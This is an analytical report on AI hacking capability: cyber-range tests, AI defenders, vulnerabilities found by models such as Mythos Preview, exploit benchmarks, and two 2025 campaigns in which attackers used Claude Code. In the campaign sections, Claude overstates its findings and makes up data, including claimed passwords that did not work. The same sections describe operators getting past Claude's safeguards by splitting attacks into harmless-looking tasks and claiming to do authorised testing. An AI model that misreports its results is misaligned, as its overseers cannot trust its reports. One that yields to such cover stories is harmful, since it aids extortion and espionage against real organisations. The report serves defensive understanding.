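| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. The widely quoted figures of 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 come from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, and the model's typical run took about three times as long.

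Luck can't explain these results. The 95% interval for 12 successes in 12 runs is about 76% to 100%, so the model is clearly more dependable on this network than Mythos Preview was on an easier one in April. AISI says that Zero Energy is the harder range but, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, can't quantify how much harder. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

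A model could in principle complete The Last Ones by recognising one planted flaw after another. On Zero Energy, the two Astra models formed hypotheses about how the services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. CTFs mainly reward recognising familiar mistakes, and a model that can work this way depends less on the target containing one.

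Some features of the test made it easier than a real attack. The router mistake let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI treats this access as roughly equivalent to starting with a foothold, though the models still had no credentials. One Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines had no security updates from September 2026 or later. Nobody responded to alerts, so a model could try again after an action was blocked.

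Other features may have made it harder. The range had no cloud services and no ordinary users to trick, which give a real intruder extra ways in. The models also had no internet access. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute tightened its controls on such access after an incident in August led it to pause its riskiest cyber tests. AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, so its failures don't show that it can't succeed.

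Irregular's weaker results for GPT-6 Astra, on evasion and on fully hardened targets, don't necessarily conflict with AISI's. Zero Energy followed many good practices, but it had no defenders to evade, and testers don't all mean the same thing by "hardened". AISI plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it, which should show how much the foothold helped.

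### Adding someone who fights back

A few researchers have tested attackers against defenders that respond. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker on the same simulated networks with and without AI defenders, which could repair weaknesses, watch for intruders and respond during the attack. This is a better design than comparing two different ranges, because the main difference between the runs is the defender.

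Depending on the network, the attacker's success rate was 41% to 100% without defenders and 0% to 55% with them. On two networks, one of 6 machines and one of 30, the attacker went from capturing every flag to capturing none against the most effective defence. On a military-style network, it went from taking over all 16 machines to taking over none. On a simulated business network, the defender only slowed the attacker by a factor of three and reduced the number of compromised machines by 45%, from 11 to about 6.

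The business network also shows that a defender can detect an attack quickly and still fail to stop it. A smaller model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model that the researchers used as a defender. But alias2-mini failed to replace the stolen passwords and locked itself out of the systems it was supposed to protect. The attacker gained control of 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

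Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges with AI defenders will stay challenging, because better models will improve both sides. They may be right about ranges, but it would be risky to conclude that real defenders will keep pace. In one tested arrangement, a single defender had full control of every machine from the start. Few companies would let an AI reconfigure their live systems like that, because a mistake could halt the business. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned in September 2026 that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers, as Martin reported. Several members of the Mayoral-Vilches team work for Alias Robotics, which sells AI security tools, and others work for the firm that supplied the business and military networks.

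The attackers in this study were also limited. They used models from before Mythos Preview and had only an hour on the 6- and 30-machine networks. By comparison, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted more than 15 hours. The study therefore can't show whether a defender that holds out for an hour against an older model would hold out for a day against a newer one.

Human defenders are harder to simulate. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a private set of tests based on real incidents, with monitoring tools that react to the attacker and simulated employees who vary in how easily they can be tricked. Irregular says that models commonly do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order, follow a branching plan or recover from their own errors. The article explains the method and supports the idea that chaining tasks is a separate skill, but it gives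 no scores to show how well current models do it.

### How far behind are open models?

AISI's comparison of open and closed models tests more directly whether chaining is a separate skill. GLM-5.2, which had matched Claude Opus 4.6 on single tasks, kept up with it on The Last Ones as far as step 11, then stalled. Overall, it got only about as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on single tasks but did worse on the range than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anyone predicting either model's performance on the range from its CTF score would have expected too much.

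AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the technical skill for the next step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. The difference matters to attackers because a person supervising the model could fix a planning problem by prompting it with what it has found and what to try next, but would need expertise to supply a missing exploit.

These open models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models from most of 2025. The upper end comes from the cyber ranges, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it has few of them. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

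Open models are cheap to run. A full run on the range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus 4.6. But retries only help if each attempt has some chance of success, which isn't the case when a model always gets stuck at the same step.

If a seven-month gap held, an open model would match the first version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones in about November 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in about June 2027. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made from April 2026, so these dates are only projections. They matter because the developer of an open model can't keep its safeguards in place, monitor how people use it or withdraw it.

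## What do the real vulnerabilities found by AI show?

Software in daily use tests AI systems differently from a cyber range, whose flaws its builders either put there or overlooked. If a model reports an unknown flaw in a web browser, the browser's maintainers can check it, and the model can't have memorised a published solution. AI systems clearly do well on this test. In April 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. But people had checked only a small share of them by then, and turning a reported flaw into a working attack takes several more steps.

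### From a suspected flaw to a usable attack

A flaw helps an attacker against a particular organisation only if it gets through six stages:

1. **Reported.** A person or an AI suspects a flaw and describes it.
2. **Confirmed.** The flaw is real and affects security.
3. **Serious.** Using it would give an attacker something worth having.
4. **Exploitable.** Someone can build a working exploit, even with the usual defences switched on.
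5. **Present and reachable.** The organisation runs the affected version, and the attacker can get at it.
6. **Unpatched.** The organisation hasn't installed a fix.

Most suspected flaws are ruled out early. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes this process at curl, a data-transfer tool led by Daniel Stenberg and installed on billions of devices. The project's seven-person security team tries to reproduce each report, dismisses most of them, and moves ordinary bugs to a public list. The few that remain get a severity rating and a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, a public identifier for the flaw.

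A CVE is good evidence for the second stage, but the lack of one is only weak evidence against it, because some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory. Malcolm (2026), in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, looked up the three examples Anthropic gave in February when it announced more than 500 finds. None seemed to have a CVE. That was a reason to ask for more evidence about the rest, but not to dismiss them.

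Four of Mythos Preview's own finds got to different stages. They come from Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical account of the model:

- A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing library, was real but not critical, and Anthropic thought it would be hard to exploit.
- A flaw in a program that runs virtual machines could probably crash the host computer, but the model failed to build a working exploit for it.
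- A 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD let an outsider crash machines remotely, which is useful for disruption but doesn't give access to files.
- A flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, gave an outsider full control without a password, and the model wrote the exploit by itself.

Even the FreeBSD exploit only works on organisations that run the affected service, expose it to the attacker and haven't patched it.

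### Finds from 2024 and 2025

Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches code for flaws, made one of the first well-known finds. In November 2024 Google announced that it had discovered an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a database engine used in most phones and browsers. The developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release, so ordinary users were never exposed to it. In July 2025 Google announced a second SQLite flaw, which it said attackers already knew about and were preparing to use. In August Google said Big Sleep had reported 20 flaws in open-source software.

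XBOW, a security company, tested live systems instead of source code. In June 2025, its AI reached the top of the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform where companies reward outsiders for reporting flaws. XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports. Companies had fixed 132 of the flaws and accepted another 303 without fixing them yet, together about 41% of the reports. Others were still waiting for a decision. These finds are good evidence for the fifth stage, since the flaws were in real companies' live systems. The AI found them without help, but XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before submission. The ranking is weaker evidence of skill, because it rewards volume and software can test far more systems than a person can.

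Google and XBOW couldn't know how many flaws their systems had missed, but DARPA, the US defence research agency, could count missed flaws in the August 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge because it had planted them in open-source software. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws with no human help. Together the systems found most of the planted flaws (54) and fixed 43. They also found 18 real flaws that DARPA hadn't planted. The average cost was about $152 per task. The result is as much about defence as attack, because the systems scored points for repairs as well as discoveries.

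### Firefox, and the step from flaw to exploit

The number of confirmed finds rose quickly in Anthropic's work with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6, all of them real. Mozilla counted 22 of them as vulnerabilities and fixed most of those in Firefox 148. Two releases later, it fixed 271 vulnerabilities found while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* reports that this was more than 20 times Mozilla's monthly average.

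The 271 vulnerabilities are much better evidence than a count of unreviewed reports, because Mozilla accepted and repaired them, but they don't show how many an attacker could have used. A separate experiment by Carlini and colleagues is more informative about that. They gave each model vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages, and asked for working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

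Mozilla had already fixed these flaws, and an attacker who takes over the JavaScript engine doesn't yet control the computer. Browsers run web code in a sandbox, which limits the damage an attacker can do from there. But in another test, Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities to escape a browser's sandbox and then the operating system's.

Most crashes still don't become exploits. Anthropic also ran its models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels but took full control of the program only ten times. Counting all 595 as usable attacks would overstate the danger about 60-fold. But the ten targets were fully patched, and Opus 4.6 had not taken control of any.

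### How many of the "thousands" have people checked?

The announcement in April 2026 launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview so they could fix their software before similar models became widely available. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had identified thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. People had reviewed 198 reports and given exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases, and Anthropic extrapolated from these reviews. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities.

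The April sample of 198 wasn't random, because Anthropic was sending its highest-severity finds for review first. Six weeks later, people had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 open-source finds that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and high or critical. The model's severity ratings were therefore noticeably less reliable than the April sample suggested.

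The claim of "thousands" still held after the correction. If 62.4% held for all 6,202, there would be about 3,870 serious flaws, and Anthropic made much the same projection. By May the claim was based on over a thousand checked cases, whereas in April it had been mostly extrapolation.

The next table tracks open-source finds of all severities, except where noted. The May figures come from Anthropic's update and Coopersmith's (2026) *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard, which also includes finds by other Claude models.

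| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 (high and critical only) | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,587 (high and critical only) | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a "candidate" as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has checked it. Outside firms had reviewed about 17% of the candidates by November. Of the 5,087 reports to maintainers, Anthropic sent 3,225 directly, without a review by one of these firms, in many cases because maintainers had asked for everything at once.

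The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched rose from about 6% in May to 12% in November, which is still low. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. The first complaint was a little early, because the usual deadline for a fix is 90 days, but the November figure largely supports it. Anthropic responded to the second by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each find. Outsiders can use it to confirm that the details haven't changed once they are published, but until then they have to take the seriousness of the flaw on trust.

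Press coverage used a lower number of fixes than the dashboard's total of 629. VulnCheck, a security company, counted 217 from Anthropic's public ledger of individual finds in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), and Poireault (2026) repeated the figure in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. VulnCheck had also found 442 CVEs that it could credit to Anthropic, so 217 is evidently too low as an estimate of all confirmed finds, and probably of those that had been fixed.

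The ledger marks more than 1,600 entries as duplicates, which Anthropic defines as repeats of its own finds. VulnCheck seems to have misread these when it also cited them as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the same flaws first. The duplicates do show that earlier totals were inflated, and Anthropic lowered three of those totals in November for this reason.

VulnCheck found evidence of real attacks using only two of the 442 CVEs. This suggests that Mythos's published finds had not yet caused a wave of attacks. It is much weaker evidence about the thousands of unpublished flaws, which attackers can't use unless they discover them independently. The count also excludes attacks that nobody noticed.

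The vulnerabilities the 50 partners found themselves are harder to assess. Anthropic says they found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity in the first weeks, mostly in private code. Cloudflare, which handles a large part of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. The partners are in a good position to judge flaws in their own software, but outsiders can't check the total.

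### What curl's maintainers found

Curl publishes its verdicts, so outsiders can follow individual reports through the stages. Mythos Preview's first report on curl, in May 2026, listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), the security team spent several hours on them and confirmed only one, of low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already covered, and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model had been "primarily marketing", though he also thought that AI tools in general were far better at finding flaws than older code scanners.

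The next big test came in November, when Anthropic's automated scanning service sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdict:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Only 11% of the 45 reports to curl were vulnerabilities, while Anthropic counts 94.2% of reviewed finds as "true positives" on its dashboard. Much of the gap comes from what is included in each figure. Anthropic's includes real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, for instance because an attacker could never reach them, and flaws that someone else had already reported. At curl, 41 of the reports (91%) described a real problem, but the model was usually wrong that it mattered for security.

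Curl had also recently raised its bar for a low-severity vulnerability, which lowered the 11% somewhat. Flaws are also unusually hard to find in curl because AI tools from other companies had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes before Mythos Preview's first scan. A project that nobody has scanned before would probably yield more serious flaws.

A scan that finds nothing doesn't mean that no vulnerabilities remain. In late August, both Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security had stopped finding anything new in curl. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that within days, a tool from the security company Aisle found six more vulnerabilities that received CVEs. That article is on Aisle's own website, but *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) credits the company with 35 published curl vulnerabilities over about a year, more than anyone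 else has ever found. Aisle's results are also a reason to doubt that Mythos was uniquely good at finding vulnerabilities. Mythos's lead over other models is much clearer in writing exploits.

### Benchmarks built from known flaws

Researchers can test models more systematically on flaws that have already been found and fixed, because they know the right answers and can give every model the same problems. But these benchmarks skip the first stages of finding a flaw, since one is certainly there, and most also give the model a rough description of it.

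| Benchmark | What the model gets | What it must produce | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | A web application with a critical flaw, and in one version a description | A successful attack on the application | Up to 13% of 40 flaws (2025) |
| CyberGym | A description and the old source code | An input that triggers the flaw | 83% of 1,507 flaws (Mythos Preview) |
| ExploitGym | Source code, a description, an input that triggers the flaw, and a running target | An exploit that runs the attacker's code | 157 of 898 flaws, or 17% (Mythos Preview) |
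| ExploitBench | The flawed version of Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the fix | A full exploit that also escapes the engine's sandbox | 21 of 41 flaws, or 51% (Mythos Preview) |

The last two results come from *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Opus 4.6 completed only 15 of the ExploitGym tasks, while a model released two months later completed about ten times as many. Mythos Preview's scores date from spring 2026 and probably no longer show what the best models can do. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and reported that it was better at finding vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

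The main difference between CyberGym and ExploitGym is that CyberGym requires a model to prove that a flaw exists, while ExploitGym requires it to exploit the flaw. ExploitGym provides an input that triggers the flaw, which is what a model has to produce in CyberGym, yet scores on ExploitGym are far lower. A two-hour limit lowered ExploitGym's scores, but the testers had switched off security features that make exploits harder to write. ExploitBench left its sandbox on and gave each model up to six tries at each flaw.

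How much a model's score falls between CTFs and real software depends heavily on which CTF score is used for comparison. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) says that CVE-Bench showed a fall of 3.5 to 6 times. But CVE-Bench's main result is the 13% success rate, and calculating a fall requires a CTF score as well. The fall is about sixfold from the 80% that the paper cites for an agent on a popular hacking-practice site, but only about 1.3-fold from the 17.5% that the best model originally scored on Cybench. The 3.5-to-6 figure therefore shouldn't be quoted as a general estimate of the drop on real software.

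The ratio isn't stable for newer models either. Mythos Preview solved about 70% of AISI's expert CTFs, which is four times its success rate on ExploitGym but only 1.4 times its rate on ExploitBench. The tasks differ in difficulty, time limits and number of attempts, as well as in whether the software is real. To measure the drop from CTFs to real software properly, researchers would have to test the same model, with the same tools and budget, on CTFs and real flaws that take experts equally long.

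CTFs usually leave out some of the difficulty of real software, because the organisers set up the database and get the model past the login page. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce 80 known web flaws. The agents did reasonably well when the flaw was in a single library, but consistently failed when the application needed several services running together. Their performance also dropped by over a third when they had incomplete login information. The agents used models that are now old, so newer ones may not fail in the same way.

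Dahiya and colleagues also found that six leading models wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of harmless functions as vulnerable. This is hard to square with Firefox's 112 correct reports out of 112 until one looks at the method. Their models had to judge one function at a time, whereas Anthropic's could run the program and see whether it crashed. An AI that can test its suspicions will make far fewer false reports. (Dahiya and colleagues also work for a company that builds specialised security models, and its model came out best.)

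### Is finding the flaw the hard part of an attack?

People most worried by these results tend to argue that the difficulty of finding vulnerabilities was what held attackers back. Finding a zero-day in well-tested software used to take a rare specialist weeks or months, so few groups could do it, and they saved their finds for valuable targets. A model makes this much cheaper. Anthropic spent under $20,000 on the thousand runs that found the OpenBSD flaw and produced several dozen other findings. Its engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for a way to take over a program remotely, and had a working exploit the next morning.

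This argument is strongest where finding the flaw is most of the attack, as with smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that can hold large sums of money. Their code is often public, and anyone can reach them. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 contracts that thieves had robbed in 2026. In simulation, Mythos Preview exploited all 12, for a total of $35 million. It had eight attempts at each, which a real thief might not get.

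The usual reply is that most intruders, including those behind the AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC saw in autumn 2026, break in without using new flaws, and that a zero-day often gives an attacker only initial access.

The strength of this reply depends on the target. A company with old, unpatched software and reused passwords was already easy to break into, so cheap zero-days add little to its risk. A company that patches promptly and uses multi-factor authentication has closed the usual ways in, so an attacker set on that particular company may need a new flaw to get in.

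The line between new and known flaws also matters less than it used to. When a software maker releases a fix, anyone can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. ExploitBench tests almost exactly this by giving the model the fix and having it work back to an exploit. A model that is good at this makes each security update a risk for everyone who hasn't installed it yet.

### Fixes take time to arrive

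Defenders can run the same models, and attackers can't use a flaw that defenders have already found and fixed. Companies can do this quickly with their own code. Anthropic says that customers of its Claude Security product patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, far more than open-source maintainers had patched by then of those Mythos found. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

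Curl received more than one security report a day in May 2026, four to five times the 2024 rate. The reports are now typically accurate, as Stenberg (2026) points out in *ignore the slop*, so maintainers can't simply ignore them. By mid-November, Stenberg had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in curl that year. AI sometimes helps with repairs too, but most patches that came with Anthropic's 45 reports still needed human work.

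False alarms are also a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers. Curl's team had to assess all 45 reports to find five minor vulnerabilities. An attacker can have the AI try to exploit each suspected flaw and keep only the exploits that work.

Anthropic has put more resources into defence. In June, it extended access to about 150 more organisations, including power, water and health care providers. Its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), identified checking and patching as the bottleneck. In August, the company added a $35 million fund for open-source security, announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

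A patch doesn't protect users until they install it. Anthropic said in May that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That figure covers only the time until the maintainer releases the fix, and it presumably leaves out the many bugs that had no patch yet. Moody's, the credit-rating firm, found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026. If attackers have an exploit five days after a fix comes out, which was the average in 2023, an organisation that takes 90 days to install the fix is exposed for 85 days. Firefox can update itself on most people's computers within days, but a hospital or a water company may have to wait until it can safely take a machine out of service.

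## What did the AI-run intrusions reported in 2025 consist of?

Attackers were using AI against real organisations well before any model could find hundreds of flaws in Firefox. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed two campaigns in which people had used its model Claude to do much of the work of breaking into networks and stealing data. In both, the attackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets the model run commands on a computer instead of only suggesting them. Nearly all public information about these campaigns comes from Anthropic, which could see what Claude did but not everything else that happened.

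### One criminal and at least 17 organisations

Anthropic calls the first campaign GTG-2002. According to its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), a single criminal stole data from organisations in several countries and threatened to release it unless they paid. The targets included government bodies, health care providers, emergency services, religious institutions and a defence contractor. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

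The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions containing preferred methods, a way of ranking targets and a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude then scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses, searched victims' networks for important servers and collected passwords. It disguised an existing hacking tool so that antivirus software wouldn't recognise it, and tried other disguises when the first ones failed. After the theft it sorted the stolen files, used victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote customised ransom notes.

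It is less clear how independent Claude was. OODA Loop reported that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". But in November, when arguing that a newer case was more serious, Anthropic wrote that people had been "very much in the loop directing operations" in the earlier one. It also wrote that the criminal had started from remote connections that were already compromised, which leaves open how much of the initial break-in Claude did. The two descriptions give different impressions, but both could be true if Claude worked at every stage while a person directed it.

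The number of victims is also uncertain. Anthropic wrote that the operation had "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations in a month, but The Japan Times (2025) reported the figure without that qualification. Anthropic did not report whether any victims paid a ransom. It published simulated ransom notes and instruction files instead of the originals.

### Thirty targets and a handful of break-ins

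Anthropic detected the second campaign, GTG-1002, in mid-September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025), published on 13 November, attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) put the number at "as many as four", which would be about 13% of the targets. None was into the US government, though Anthropic wouldn't comment on whether the group had tried.

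The operators began by building a framework, software that took a target, divided the attack into small tasks and passed these to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked harmless by itself. The operators also got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for security firms that were testing the targets' defences. Anthropic divides what followed into six stages:

| Stage | What Claude did | What the operators did |
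|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped networks and services, for several targets at once | Reviewed the findings |
| Breaking in | Looked for flaws, wrote exploits and tested them | Approved the move to actual exploitation |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and certificates and tested where they worked | Authorised their use, especially on sensitive systems |
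| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Documented the whole attack | Apparently passed the access on to other teams |

In a shorter summary under the same title, Anthropic estimated that people stepped in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". A "campaign" here seems to mean the attack on one target. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that an operator might tell Claude to continue or stop, or ask whether it was sure of something that didn't look right.

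Claude ran publicly available network scanners, password crackers and similar programs that professional security testers use. The custom work went into connecting these tools to the model. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified to Congress in December 2025 that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

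Claude also frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data, according to Anthropic. For example, it claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which used up some of the time they had saved. Anthropic didn't publish an error rate, so outsiders can't tell how much time the checking took.

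These false reports are a problem for investigators too, because a break-in reported in Claude's logs may not have occurred. That is presumably why Anthropic counted only the intrusions it had validated, though it didn't explain how it validated them. The true number could be higher than four.

### Was it a Chinese state group?

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in its attribution but didn't explain why, as The Record's *Chinese state hackers used Anthropic AI systems in dozens of attacks* pointed out. Klein gave some reasons in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese groups, and the targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took lunch breaks according to Graham, had weekends off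 and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday.

Working during office hours is weak evidence of who an attacker is, since many people share a time zone and a schedule can be faked. Overlapping infrastructure would be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic has kept those details private. The Chinese embassy in Washington replied that tracing cyberattacks is complex and accused the US of using the subject to smear China.

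Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose maker could watch them, and speculated that they wanted to be noticed. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better at this work than the alternatives, as Graham thought. That would also explain why a group that carefully hid its network connections still took the risk of being watched.

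### What is the 80–90% a share of?

The best-known claim about GTG-1002 is that AI did 80–90% of it. Anthropic has finished that sentence in several ways:

| Where Anthropic gave the figure | What the AI did 80–90% of |
|---|---|
| Full report, opening summary | "tactical operations" |
| Full report, main text | "all tactical work" |
| Summary on its website | "the campaign" |
| Graham's written testimony | "campaign tasks" |
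| Graham's spoken testimony | the work "that previously required humans to do" |

Tactical work is narrower than a campaign, because it presumably excludes choosing the targets and deciding what to do with the stolen data. The broader versions of the claim spread more widely. The Wall Street Journal applied the 80% to 90% figure to "the attack", and the headline of Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) gave only the top of the range.

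Anthropic made the estimate itself from the "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns" in its records. It did not publish the calculation or the unit, but its two worked examples allow a rough check of what the unit might have been.

The 80–90% share attributed to Claude probably wasn't a share of time. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes. If longer runs had longer reviews, Claude's share of the time was about 95% to 97%. If Claude spent four hours on an attack, people would have had to spend 27 to 60 minutes to account for 10–20% of the time.

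The unit can't have been requests either. Claude made thousands of requests at the campaign's peak, while humans made a few decisions per target, so Claude's share by that count would have been well over 99%.

Counting tasks fits better. The first example lists 14 actions by Claude and two by the operator, and the second lists nine and two. Claude's share is therefore 88% in the first and 82% in the second, both inside Anthropic's range. This may be a coincidence, and the share depends on how finely the list is divided, which makes it closer to a description than a measurement. In both examples, the operator's two actions are reviewing Claude's findings and approving the next step. Counting these as one action would raise Claude's share to 93% and 90%.

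Klein and Graham also estimated that Claude had done the work of about ten people, with one human operator in charge. Graham called this estimate preliminary and offered the 80–90% figure as an illustration of it. The two figures are therefore probably not independent, so their closeness (ten workers out of eleven is 91%) doesn't confirm either one.

### What the percentage leaves out

Dividing the work between "AI" and "humans" leaves out the framework, which people wrote before the attacks began. Anthropic says the framework tracked each attack, moved it from one stage to the next and combined the results from different sessions. Some of Claude's apparent independence was therefore ordinary software following its programmers' plan. Klein told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part of the system and took the most human effort.

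As a hypothetical example, suppose Claude worked for 10 hours on each of 30 targets and the operators spent half an hour on each. Claude's share of the hours would be 95%. Counting another 300 hours for people to build the framework would cut that share to 49%. But if the operators reused the framework until they had attacked 300 targets, Claude's share would rise to 87%. The human contribution was probably much larger than 10–20% the first time, and it could shrink with every reuse.

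Anthropic also says it can see only how people use Claude. If the operators did some work by hand or with another company's model, or if other teams took over a network after the break-in, most of that effort would not appear in Anthropic's records. Anthropic therefore can't have measured the "total effort" of which it says people contributed 10–20%.

Even a perfectly measured share of the work would not show how hard that work was. Network scanners have done nearly all of the scanning in cyberattacks for decades, but nobody concludes that they carry out 90% of an attack. The four to six decisions that people made at each target may have needed more judgement than the hundreds of steps between them, or they may have been little more than clicks on "continue". Anthropic's account partly supports both views, because the reviews lasted only minutes but had to catch Claude's false claims.

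The percentage is least useful for judging what the attackers could have done without AI. A state intelligence service could presumably have assigned ten people to the job, in which case Claude saved it some salaries and perhaps a few weeks. The lone criminal in GTG-2002 had no team, and for someone in that position the same share of automation might make an otherwise impossible attack possible. Neither campaign provides the comparison between attacks with and without AI that is needed to measure this uplift.

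### The critics' case

Many security researchers reacted to the November report with disbelief or irritation, complaining mainly that it gave them nothing to check. Reports of this kind usually include indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses or digital fingerprints of files, which other organisations can search for on their own networks, but Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the report contained no actionable intelligence. The Stack reported that a specialist in offensive security who writes as djnn listed other omissions, including the names of the tools, the kind of information stolen and any advice on recognising an AI agent in a network. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer, according to its article *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025).

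The Stack contrasted this with a report that the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier. Volexity also thought that a group it linked to China was using language models. It published indicators and explained its reasoning, which relied on the group's nonsensical decisions, pace and variety of campaigns. Volexity admitted that no single piece of evidence was conclusive. Volexity's report suggests that Anthropic could have given more detail without making its own investigation useless.

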